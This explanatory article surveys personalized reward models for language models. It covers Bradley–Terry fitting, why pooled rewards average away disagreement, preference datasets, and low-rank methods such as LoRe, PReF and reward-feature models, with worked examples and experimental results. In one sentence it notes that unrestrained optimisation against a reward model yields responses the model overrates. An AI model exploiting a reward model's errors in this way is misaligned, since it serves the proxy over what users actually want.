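# Personal reward models for language models: learning each user's preferences from few comparisons

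## One reward model for everyone, and why one per person runs out of data

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers fit it to choices that people have made between responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. They usually use one reward model for everyone. A personal reward model should give its highest score to the response that one particular person would pick, even when most other people would pick a different one. Hardly anyone makes enough choices to fit a separate model for them, so methods for personal reward models use mostly the same model for everyone and estimate only a small part of it for each person.

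### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual order of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates answers that people have written, and finally learns from comparisons. Comparisons are used because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and the person's preference between them. In one of their examples, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this can change, and the person preferred the second answer.

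Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the other one and $r$ the reward. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the person picks the better-scored response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the model means looking for the $r$ under which the choices that people actually made were as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the logistic loss, summed over all comparisons:

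$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

The loss is near zero when the preferred response scores far above the other, 0.69 when the two tie, and roughly as large as the gap between them when the preferred response scores far below. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. Scores for different prompts are not comparable either, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

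In practice $r$ is a language model with a new last layer. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding $e(x,y)$, a list of $D$ numbers, and a "reward head" of $D$ weights turns the embedding into one score. Liu and colleagues list values of $D$ from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. If the network stays frozen and only the head is trained, the task is logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. Two papers on personal rewards, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), start from frozen embeddings of this kind, with $D = 4{,}096$.

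The finished reward model is then used to guide the language model's responses. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the language model's earlier behaviour. This penalty is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions over responses. It is included because the reward model is only an estimate, and unrestrained optimisation tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. A simpler method is to sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. With either method, the reward model's errors about what a person wants directly affect the responses that person gets.

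### What pooling does to disagreement

The Bradley–Terry formula does not specify whose choice it describes. The standard practice is to train one pooled reward model on everyone's comparisons, ignoring who made them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a Google DeepMind paper, that this in effect assumes a single user whose preferences are the population's average. The pooled model targets the probability of preferring one response to the other, averaged over users.

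They illustrate this with a subjective question that has two possible responses, where 51% of users prefer the first and 49% the second. A developer who doesn't know who is asking can always give the first response, which disappoints 49% of users every time, or give each response as often as people prefer it, which disappoints everyone about half the time. More pooled data doesn't help, because the 51% estimate is already correct.

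By the Bradley–Terry formula, the pooled model would turn a 51% preference into a reward gap of $\log(0.51/0.49)$, or about 0.04. That is practically a tie, even though every one of these users may have a firm opinion.

Barreto and colleagues restate the example as a game. Write $\bar z(h)$ for the probability that user $h$ prefers the first response. A player who must choose a response before learning who the user is can expect at best $\max(\mathbb{E}\bar z,\, 1-\mathbb{E}\bar z)$. A player who chooses afterwards can expect $\mathbb{E}\max(\bar z,\, 1-\bar z)$, which is never smaller. If 51% of users always want the first response and 49% always want the second, knowing the user raises the expected score from 0.51 to 1. But if every user is nearly indifferent and picks the first response 51% of the time, the expected score stays at 0.51. The two populations produce the same pooled statistics,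 so telling them apart requires several comparisons from each rater, labeled with the rater's ID. Whether personal reward models are worth having depends on which population real people resemble more, and the 51 to 49 example doesn't show which.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, largely assumes the first population. In her example, 60% of annotators like direct responses and 40% like careful caveats, and a model trained on the average becomes direct. She adds that the problem compounds for people who are in the minority on several matters at once. The arithmetic supports her, since with three independent 60 to 40 splits, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three. Her broader claim that averaged training fully satisfies no one also requires these preferences to be firm and stable, which her position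 paper does not measure.

Pooling also has an advantage when users agree. Almost everyone wants the same answer to the question about the South African president, so a pooled model can learn from everyone's comparisons at once.

### The opposite extreme, and how much data there is

Another option is to fit a separate reward model to each person, using only their own comparisons. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) briefly dismisses this as impractical because it would require gathering enough data for every user and storing a separate copy of the model for each. Storage is the weaker objection, since a private reward head on a shared frozen network is only $D$ numbers. But each user would still have to provide enough comparisons to fit their own head.

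A person who makes $n$ comparisons supplies $n$ difference vectors, each with 4,096 coordinates. If $n$ is below 4,096 and none of these vectors is a linear combination of the others, some reward head fits all of the person's answers perfectly. Another head would fit equally well if every answer were reversed, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the head has learned anything. Infinitely many heads fit the same answers, and the prediction for a new pair depends heavily on the rule for choosing among them.

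So how large is $n$? Four datasets recur in this research, and they differ a good deal.

PRISM is the best known of these datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts. In the first turn, up to four different models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider. Only the highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two sampled answers for the participant to rate at each later turn. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that the 21 models used were the frontier models of 2023.

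*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. (Eldagla and colleagues give it 15,000 participants, but that figure belongs to a separate survey in the same paper.) Annotators pick one response out of four at each turn. Zhang and colleagues had found that responses sampled independently tend to express the same values, which leaves a person with other values nothing to choose. For the opening turn, they therefore had a model write three deliberately different responses together and added a default one. They also tested the idea on PRISM's prompts, with an automatic judge picking the winners according to a given value, such as traditional or secular. Fine-tuning on ordinary candidates barely moved the models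 towards that value. With deliberately varied candidates, the tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90% of cases. A choice between two near-identical answers reveals little about the chooser, so the variety of the candidates matters as well as the number of comparisons.

Reddit TL;DR is an older, narrower dataset in which workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. According to *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), each record holds the post, both summaries and the worker's ID. The dataset has few workers but many comparisons from each. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) used only the five busiest workers, with 5,373 comparisons from each.

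PersonalLLM's users are all simulated. Zollo and colleagues took 10,402 prompts, collected eight responses to each from strong models, and had ten existing reward models score every response. Each user is a random weighting of those ten scores. Experimenters can therefore choose how many comparisons each user provides; *PAFO* (2026), for instance, simulated 100 users with 20 samples each. Zollo and colleagues offer these users as a testbed for methods and do not claim that they closely resemble humans.

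| Dataset | Who judges | Judgements per person | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | median 19, in 6 conversations | Zhang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators | median 67, in 26 conversations | Zhang and colleagues |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 workers with at least 50 annotations | about 4,000 on average | Bose and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | simulated users | free choice; 45 or 9 in this case | Bose and colleagues |

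19 or 67 judgements are far too few to estimate 4,096 unknowns. PRISM participants took 70 minutes on average to complete the survey and conversations. At that pace, one person would need about 250 hours to make 4,096 judgements. Only the TL;DR workers came near that many, and they were paid to annotate summaries, unlike ordinary chatbot users. To make their experiment more realistic, Bose and colleagues discard most of the TL;DR data and keep only 100 or 150 comparisons per worker for training.

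Papers count PRISM data in different units, so their per-user figures are not directly comparable. Bose and colleagues report about 3.8 training examples per user, while Eldagla and colleagues, starting from the same conversations, report a median of 15 pairs per user (between 8 and 32) in the held-out part alone. Bose and colleagues drop participants with fewer than six dialogues, which leaves an average of seven, and use half of them for training, so 3.8 is about what one example per dialogue would give. Zhang and colleagues evidently count turns, since their total of 27,172 comparisons is exactly the number of human messages with a set of responses in PRISM. Another method pairs the winner of each turn with every response it beat. PRISM has 68,371 rated responses in 27,172 sets, so subtracting one winner per set gives 41,199 such pairs, or about 27 per participant. Half of that is roughly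 14, close to the held-out median that Eldagla and colleagues report.

The larger counts slightly overstate how much each user has told us. When one response beats three others in the same turn, that makes three pairs, but the user has judged only one set of answers. Later turns are also less informative than first turns, because both answers come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that their ratings lie closer together. Counting several pairs per choice probably also explains much of the gap in Community Alignment between the median of 67 choices per annotator and the median of 225 pairs in the subsample used by Eldagla and colleagues. They also restricted that subsample to English and to users with at least 50 usable pairs.

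### Filling in a mostly empty matrix

Recommender systems faced this shortage long before chatbots did. A film service has thousands of films, and each customer has rated a few dozen. The classical remedy, collaborative filtering, uses other customers' ratings to fill the gaps in one customer's. Picture a matrix $P$ with a row for each of $N$ users and a column for each of $M$ items, where an entry is the reward that the user attaches to the item. Almost all entries are missing. To fill them in, one assumes that the matrix has low rank, meaning that it factors as

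$$P = WR$$

with $W$ of size $N \times K$ and $R$ of size $K \times M$, for some small $K$. In the film case, $R$ might record how funny and how violent each film is, and $W$ how much each customer cares about either. Nobody has to name these qualities in advance. They come out of the fit, as whatever $K$ rows best account for the ratings of everyone together.

With 1,000 users, 10,000 items and $K = 5$, the full matrix has ten million entries, while $W$ and $R$ together have 55,000. Once $R$ is learned, a new user adds only five unknowns, which a handful of answers can partly determine. Bose and colleagues build on collaborative ranking, a variant in which users compare items instead of rating them. The data records only which of two entries in a row is larger, and the Bradley–Terry model links that choice to the difference between them.

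The low-rank assumption is that people's tastes differ in a few shared ways, rather than each in its own way. If it is false, the factorisation averages away the personal differences. PRISM and Community Alignment can be used to test the assumption, but PersonalLLM can't, because its users are mixtures of ten fixed reward models and so have rank at most ten.

Moving the idea from films to text raises two difficulties. The first is the number of items. An item is now a prompt together with a response, and Bose and colleagues note that the number of possible items grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the context length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (word pieces) and a modest context length of 2,048 tokens, that number has more than nine thousand digits, so we can't build a table $R$ with one column per item.

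The second difficulty is that few users judge the same items. Classical matrix completion can relate customers through their film ratings because many of them have seen the same films, but it can't relate users through an item that only one of them has judged. In PRISM every participant writes their own prompts, so each prompt has one annotator. For TL;DR, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that most comparisons had a single labeller. Community Alignment was designed to have more overlap, and includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

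Embeddings avoid both problems. Two people who never judged the same response may still both have picked the shorter, more cautious response of each pair they saw, and the embeddings of those responses can reflect the similarity. So we replace the table $R$ with $K$ basis reward functions, which take the embedding of any text and return $K$ scores. Each user still has a row of $K$ user weights.

### Seen users, unseen users and the measure of success

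Splitting the reward model into a shared part and a personal part divides users into two groups. Seen users are those whose comparisons were used to learn the shared part. Unseen users arrive later, and their personal numbers are estimated from a few of their own comparisons while the shared part stays fixed. Barreto and colleagues call this step adaptation. Bose and colleagues, for example, divide their PRISM participants into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. Predicting new choices is harder for unseen users, who will make up nearly all of a deployed chatbot's users.

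For both groups the usual measure is held-out pairwise accuracy. Researchers keep some of a user's comparisons out of training and count the share for which the model scores the preferred response higher:

$$\text{accuracy}_u = \frac{\#\{\text{held-out pairs with } r_u(x,y^+) > r_u(x,y^-)\}}{\#\{\text{held-out pairs}\}}$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function for user $u$. Guessing gives 50%. A pooled model that always backs the majority gets 51% on the contested question of Barreto and colleagues, where a perfect personal model would get 100%. On the South African president both would score near 100%. The possible gain from personalising therefore depends on how many of the held-out pairs divide people, and also on how consistent people are, since nobody can predict a choice that its maker would reverse the next day. Accuracy for one person is very noisy as well. With 15 held-out pairs the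 standard error is about 13 percentage points, too coarse to tell a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, so only averages over many users carry weight.

There are $N$ users, who make $n$ comparisons each. $K$ basis reward functions span the ways in which users differ, and $D$ is the embedding width. Bose and colleagues write $B$ for $K$, Barreto and colleagues write $m$ for the number of raters and $d$ for $K$, and Eldagla and colleagues write $d$ for the embedding width.

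## A user's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions

In 2025 three research groups proposed nearly the same personal reward model at almost the same time. Bose and colleagues call it LoRe, for low-rank reward modeling, and Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call it PReF. In each version, a user's reward is the sum of the $K$ basis reward functions $\phi_k$, each multiplied by that user's weight on it:

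$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that user $u$ prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is then

$$P_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(w_u \cdot d), \qquad d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$$

Suppose there are two basis functions, and the first response scores 2 points higher than the second on one and 1 point lower on the other, so $d = (2, -1)$. For a user with weights (0.9, 0.1), the reward gap is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 1 = 1.7$, and this user prefers the first response with a probability of about 0.85. For a user with weights (0.1, 0.9), the gap is $-0.7$ and the probability is about 0.33. A pooled reward model fitted to both users would predict about 0.59, the average, which is too low for the first user and too high for the second.

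The weights do not depend on the prompt, so a few of a user's choices about cooking can help predict their choices about politics. This is a strong assumption, since a user may want short answers about code but long ones about their health. The model can still represent this user because $\phi$ takes the prompt as an input, and one of the functions could reward short answers to coding questions only. But each such distinction takes up one of the $K$ functions, and training will produce that function only if enough of the seen users differ in that way.

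### Learning the functions and the weights together

Training starts from the comparisons of the seen users, with both the functions and the weights unknown. Write $d_{uj}$ for the difference in scores between the preferred and the other response in user $u$'s $j$-th comparison, and $n_u$ for the number of comparisons that user made. Bose and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{u}\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u}\log\left(1+e^{-w_u\cdot d_{uj}}\right)$$

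over the functions and everyone's weights at once. This is the usual logistic loss, except that the network has $K$ outputs instead of one. Dividing by $n_u$ gives every user the same influence. PReF leaves this division out, so people who annotate more have more say in what the shared functions become.

Each comparison updates both the user's weights and the shared reward functions. If user $u$ picked $y^+$, a gradient step raises $u$'s weight on the functions where $y^+$ already scored higher. It also raises the score of $y^+$ relative to the other response on each function, in proportion to $u$'s weight on that function. Each function therefore depends mainly on the choices of users who weight it heavily.

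This is a harder optimisation problem than fitting an ordinary reward head because the weights and scores multiply each other. With a single comparison and a single basis function, the reward gap is $wd$, where $w$ is the weight and $d$ is the score difference. If $w$ and $d$ are both 1 or both $-1$, the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31. At the midpoint between these two solutions, $w$ and $d$ are both 0, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A convex loss can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so this loss isn't convex, and the result of training can depend on the starting values.

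Shenfeld and colleagues found that this made their trained models vary a lot from run to run, so PReF computes its starting point from the data. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Each known entry is a yes or a no, and most entries are missing. If we knew the true probability behind every entry, the table of log-odds would be exactly the product of the user weights and the score differences, and ordinary matrix factorisation would recover such a product. PReF treats the yes-or-no table as a noisy stand-in for the probabilities and takes its singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the best rank-$K$ approximation to a table. This gives starting weights for each user and $K$ starting scores for each pair. The reward network first learns to reproduce those scores. Then the network and the weights train together on the logistic loss, with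 a penalty on the squared length of the weight vectors, because otherwise either the weights or the scores tended to become very large.

To check whether these steps matter, Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds. Without the SVD start, results varied much more between seeds, particularly for new users. Dropping the penalty also increased this variation.

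The SVD start only works if several people have judged the same pair. If no two users share a pair, no two rows of the table have a filled column in common, so the $K$ leading components are the $K$ users with the most entries, and everyone else starts with weights of zero. PRISM has this problem because participants wrote their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o simulate the participants from the profiles they had filled in, and collected 50 judgements for each pair of responses, about 110,000 in all. Their PRISM results are therefore for simulated participants. LoRe doesn't use the SVD step and can train on PRISM's original choices, relying on the embeddings to connect responses that different people judged.

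Developers also have to choose $K$. On the simulated version of PRISM, with 40 answers from each new user, predictions improved as $K$ rose to about six, but little after that. The singular values of the preference table levelled off at around the same point, so Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using them to choose $K$ without training many models. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many functions and a large enough network, the model can turn into a separate reward model for every rater, which doesn't help predict a new user's preferences.

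### Adding a user once the functions are fixed

When an unseen user arrives, the functions stay frozen. Each of the user's comparisons is now a known list of $K$ numbers, $d_j$, and only the weights are left to find:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot d_j}\right)$$

This is logistic regression with $K$ coefficients, which is a convex problem. The function $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is convex because its second derivative, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is always positive. Here $z = w \cdot d_j$, which is linear in $w$ now that $d_j$ is fixed. A convex function of a linear function is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. The problem therefore has no bad local minima, and the starting point no longer matters. Restricting the weights, as LoRe does, keeps the problem convex as long as the set of allowed weights is convex.

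Convexity guarantees that we can find the weights that best fit the user's answers, but those weights may still be poor. After three or four answers, some $w$ will often agree with all of them. Then $2w$ fits even better, $3w$ better than that, and the weights grow without limit. PReF prevents this by penalizing large weights, and LoRe by requiring the weights to sum to one.

Storing a user takes only $K$ numbers, and adding one changes nothing for the others. Barreto and colleagues point out that a user's weights could be fitted locally, with far less computing power than it takes to train the basis functions. They concede that the simpler the adaptation is, the more the initial training has to get right. If a new user cares about something that none of the basis functions respond to, no choice of weights can express it, however many questions the user answers.

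### What the shared functions are made of

Bose and colleagues describe three ways to build $\phi$. The simplest is a linear map on frozen embeddings, $\phi(x,y) = A\,e(x,y)$, where $A$ is a matrix with $K$ rows and $D$ columns. With $D = 4{,}096$ and $K = 5$, that makes 20,480 shared numbers. The personal reward can then be written as

$$r_u(x,y) = (A^\top w_u)\cdot e(x,y)$$

so every user still has a reward head of 4,096 weights, but all these heads lie in the same five-dimensional subspace. The user's answers only have to locate the head within it.

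A small neural network can replace $A$, which lets a basis function depend on combinations of properties that a linear map can't capture. The developer can also fine-tune the earlier layers of the language model, for instance with low-rank adapters (LoRA), so that the embeddings change. Bose and colleagues used the linear map in their experiments. Barreto and colleagues instead trained Gemma 1.1 2B, a model with two billion parameters, after replacing its last layer with $K$ outputs. Adapting to a new user takes the same logistic regression in every case.

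The best option depends on what the frozen embeddings already contain. LoRe's embeddings come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and such training does little to make them capture the properties on which people disagree. Fine-tuning can recover these properties but needs more data. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared networks of different sizes on their simulated PRISM data, the larger ones generally did better, but the gap closed as the training data grew.

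### Whether weights may be negative

LoRe requires a user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so every personal reward is a weighted average of the basis functions. The set of such weights is called the simplex. Reward-feature models and PReF allow any real weights, including negative ones. Barreto and colleagues call this difference small but potentially relevant. A later method, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), also uses simplex weights but wrongly presents them as part of PReF.

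Suppose there is only one basis function, which scores how formal a response is. If the weights must lie on the simplex, every user's weight is 1, which gives a pooled reward model. If weights can be negative, a user who likes formal answers can have a weight of 1 and a user who dislikes them a weight of $-1$.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, uses weights that can be positive or negative, and splits each user's weights into a part shared by all users and a personal deviation. They created 60 personas, each of which liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and had them all judge pairs from the same pool of 1,200 responses. The personas disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. With $K = 1$, LoRe predicted 51% of the held-out choices, which is about chance, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted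 89%.

LoRe could not have passed this test at $K = 1$, because it has no personal part there. With a second basis function, it also reached 89%. The two functions can be exact opposites, so moving weight from one to the other covers every attitude from liking to disliking.

If users' signed weights over $K$ functions stay within a bounded region, the constraint requires at most one extra function. We can draw a simplex with $K+1$ corners around that region (a triangle if $K$ is 2, a tetrahedron if $K$ is 3), and LoRe can use the rewards at the corners as its basis functions. So a gap like the one between 51% and 89% is mostly a concern when $K$ is very small.

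A single signed weight also suited the personas unusually well. One number per persona predicted 89% of choices, so despite the ten concepts, the personas must have differed mostly along one dimension. Real annotators seem less opposed to one another. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the same one-function model to Community Alignment, a user's total weight was negative in only 13 of 1,000 fits.

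The simplex also limits how decisive a user can be. In the example with $d = (2, -1)$, no user on the simplex can prefer the first response with a probability above 0.88, or the second with a probability above 0.73, and reaching either limit requires putting all the weight on one function. Without the constraint, the weights could double from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.8, 0.2), which would describe a user with the same taste but firmer choices and raise the probability of preferring the first response from 0.85 to 0.97. Held-out pairwise accuracy is the same for both sets of weights because it depends only on which response scores higher. LoRe can learn basis functions with a larger scale to fit decisive users, but all users share that scale.

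### What a basis function can be called

The basis functions need not correspond to recognizable human tastes. In the 2026 variational method, each one is described as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality, but the training objective does not ensure this. If the weights can be negative, the individual functions have no fixed meaning.

We can see why by replacing the two functions in the example with their sum and their difference. The two responses, which differed by $(2, -1)$, now differ by $(1, 3)$. The weights (0.9, 0.1) become (0.5, 0.4), and the weights (0.1, 0.9) become $(0.5, -0.4)$. The reward gaps are $0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3 = 1.7$ and $0.5 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.7$, the same as before. If the original functions scored conciseness and formality, the new ones score "concise and formal" and "concise rather than formal". Both versions make identical predictions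 for every user on every pair, so we can't determine which version is right by collecting more comparisons.

The same works for any number of functions. For every invertible $K \times K$ matrix $R$,

$$\left(R^{-\top}w_u\right)\cdot\left(R\,\phi(x,y)\right) = w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

With one basis function, $R$ is a single number, and setting it to $-1$ reverses the signs of the function and all the weights. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) has the same ambiguity in a different setting, where several experts of unknown reliability compare an agent's behaviour. The method fits one shared reward and gives each expert a signed trust weight, with a negative weight reversing that expert's judgements. The comparisons alone can't determine whether the majority is right and a few experts' judgements are reversed, or the other way round. Training finds one solution or the other depending on how the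 reward was initialised.

All these changes preserve each user's reward function and the set of reward functions that the model can express, but they can change how similar users' weights are. In the example, the cosine between the two users' weight vectors is 0.22. Multiplying the second function's scores by ten and dividing its weights by ten raises the cosine to 0.75 without changing anyone's preferences. Grouping users by the similarity of their raw weights is therefore unreliable. It is better to compare the rewards that they give to the same responses or, with a linear map, their full reward heads $A^\top w_u$.

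LoRe's stricter constraints on the weights rule out most choices of $R$, but they determine the functions completely only if some users are at the corners of the simplex. Suppose there are two functions and everyone's weight on the first is between 0.3 and 0.7. We could replace the functions with two mixtures of them, one 70 to 30 and the other 30 to 70, and rescale everyone's weights to run from 0 to 1 without changing any rewards. PReF's penalty on large weights doesn't determine the functions either, because rotating a weight vector doesn't change its length.

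Shenfeld and colleagues labeled what their model had learned. They used simulated users with two traits each, drawn from seven opposed pairs such as verbose and concise. They computed the principal components of the basis functions' scores, which are the directions along which the responses varied most. They then showed GPT-4 the responses at the two ends of each component and asked what separated them. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits they had built into the users. This is decent evidence that the space as a whole captured the right tastes, but weaker evidence that any single axis represents a particular taste, because rescaling one basis function changes the components and GPT-4 will produce a label for almost any two groups of texts.

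Eldagla and colleagues avoid interpreting individual functions because the choice of $R$ can give a basis function any cosine with a "conciseness" direction without changing any prediction. When they need axes, they compute them from how users' full rewards deviate from the average, first with an SVD and then with a varimax rotation, a standard way of making each axis depend on few variables. The resulting axes don't depend on which basis the model learned, but the choice of rotation is still a convention.

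A model can predict a user's choices reliably without having recovered that user's reward direction. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each persona's fitted reward direction was closer to its own true direction than to any other persona's. Reward Basis Decomposition scored about 16 percentage points higher than LoRe on this measure, but roughly half of its fitted directions were still closest to another persona's.

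A claim about conciseness is safe if it concerns a user's whole reward. If $r_u$ consistently favours the shorter response in pairs that differ only in length, the model predicts that user $u$ likes short answers, whichever basis functions produced that result. Another option is to build a function by hand, and Barreto and colleagues suggest adding functions with an agreed meaning, such as factuality. This fixes the function's meaning, although a user's weight on it can still shift if the learned functions partly measure the same thing.

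### Tests with constructed tastes

Barreto and colleagues tested how well the model predicts new users' choices by simulating users whose preferences they knew exactly. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response. Some were superficial, such as its length, its average word length, and its share of vowels or punctuation. Others depended on grammar or meaning, such as the share of adverbs, or of words that were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property, which allows $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different users. The user always picked the response with the higher total, where liked properties added to the total and disliked ones subtracted from it. The model was not given the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own basis functions from the choices.

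The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. The default setup used 60 raters for training and 500 held-out users for testing. Each user liked any given property with a probability of 0.7, so two users disagreed about a property 42% of the time.

Accuracy on the 500 new users rose as the number of raters went from 20 to 100. Barreto and colleagues kept the amount of training per rater constant, so total training also grew fivefold, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more raters from the effect of more training. Their theory of how the error shrinks as raters are added does separate the two. Accuracy on the raters themselves fell as more were added, since the same functions had to serve more people.

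Both the pooled model and the reward-feature model did better when users had more similar tastes, but with 32 or more basis functions, the reward-feature model did almost as well when users disagreed more. In another experiment, the raters came from a population whose tastes differed from those of the new users, which hurt the pooled model much more than the reward-feature model.

With 32 basis functions, accuracy depended on the number of comparisons from the new user as follows:

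| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model reached 62.6% without asking the new user anything, so these users would have been better off with it until they had given more than five answers. Barreto and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many combinations of 13 tastes that fit a few answers. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises by only 4 points between one and five answers and then by almost 12 between five and ten.

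With only five answers from each simulated user, PReF did better than a pooled model. It had fewer weights to estimate (six or eight), penalised large weights and selected informative questions. In one of the two datasets, its simulated users were also simpler, with two traits each instead of 13. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered most.

Barreto and colleagues also compared their model with other ways of personalising, giving each method ten comparisons per new user:

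| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 62.6% |
| Pooled model with a personal last layer | 62.9% |
| Non-linear model, 3 hidden layers | 55.4% |
| Non-linear model, 5 hidden layers | 52.4% |
| Reward-feature model, $K = 32$ | 70.5% |

The closest alternative to the reward-feature model is a personal last layer. The network was first trained on everyone's choices, without information about who made them, and then each new user got their own last layer. This did almost no better than the pooled model. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing users can't capture how users differ. But the last layer had 1,024 weights to estimate from ten comparisons, against 32 in the reward-feature model, so it might have failed even if the features contained the necessary information. A fairer test would first compress the pooled features to 32 dimensions.

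The non-linear model follows the design in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. It keeps the language model frozen but learns a small network on top of it together with the new users' weights, so the problem is no longer convex and has many more parameters. Raising the number of comparisons from 10 to 100 only brought the model to 57%. This result isn't evidence against using a small network for $\phi$ in LoRe, because that network is fixed before a new user arrives.

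The last alternative was to skip the reward model and put ten of the user's past choices into a language model's prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, did no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suspected that the models were not using the examples and were applying their own standards, which have little to do with features such as vowels or adverbs. They tested this with a user who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini correctly predicted 63% of this user's choices with no examples and 62% with ten, while GPT-4o correctly predicted 64% with ten.

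This is weak evidence against personalising through the prompt. The models were instructed to act as an impartial judge, evaluate the quality of the responses and be as objective as possible. The past ratings were presented as help in understanding the task, with no mention that they came from one person whose next choice the model should predict. The models are also two years old, so these results don't show how current ones would do with clearer instructions.

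Barreto and colleagues also compared the reward-feature model with variational preference learning, a method by Poddar and colleagues (2024) that uses an encoder to turn a user's comparisons into a latent code. The two methods practically tied, at 61.6% for the reward-feature model and 61.5% for the encoder. The test had only four simulated users, who cared respectively about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Both methods had trained on these same users, so the test doesn't measure how well either method works for unseen users. Barreto and colleagues also took the encoder's figure from the original paper and could only approximate that paper's test procedure.

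Finally, Barreto and colleagues replaced the invented users with existing reward models trained on human preferences, eight for UltraFeedback and the ten in PersonalLLM. In each round, one model stood in for the new user, with 50 comparisons to adapt to, and the others served as the raters. Because such models tend to agree, they kept only pairs on which at least three disagreed with the majority. On those pairs, the reward-feature model matched or beat both the pooled model and the personal last layer in most cases. They expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because each of these reward models already averages over many people, but they did not test this.

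## How many comparisons sharing saves

### Counting the unknowns

If $N = 1{,}000$ users each get their own linear reward head on embeddings of $D = 4{,}096$ numbers, the heads contain $DN = 4{,}096{,}000$ numbers in total. If the users share $K = 8$ basis functions instead, the matrix $A$ that computes the functions contains $DK = 32{,}768$ numbers and the users' weights add $NK = 8{,}000$, for a total of 40,768, about a hundredth as many. Each new user then adds 8 numbers instead of 4,096.

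Per user, the shared model has $K + DK/N$ unknowns, which is about 41 in this example. Adding users spreads the cost of the shared matrix more thinly, but each user still has $K$ weights of their own. With the same $D$ and $K$, the three human datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Users | Unknowns per user | Judgements per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 | 827 | about 4,000 (average) |
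| PRISM | 1,500 | 30 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 17 | 67 (median) |

PRISM has fewer judgements than unknowns, while Community Alignment has about four times as many judgements as unknowns. In TL;DR, the whole matrix has to be estimated from 40 workers, which is feasible only because each made thousands of judgements.

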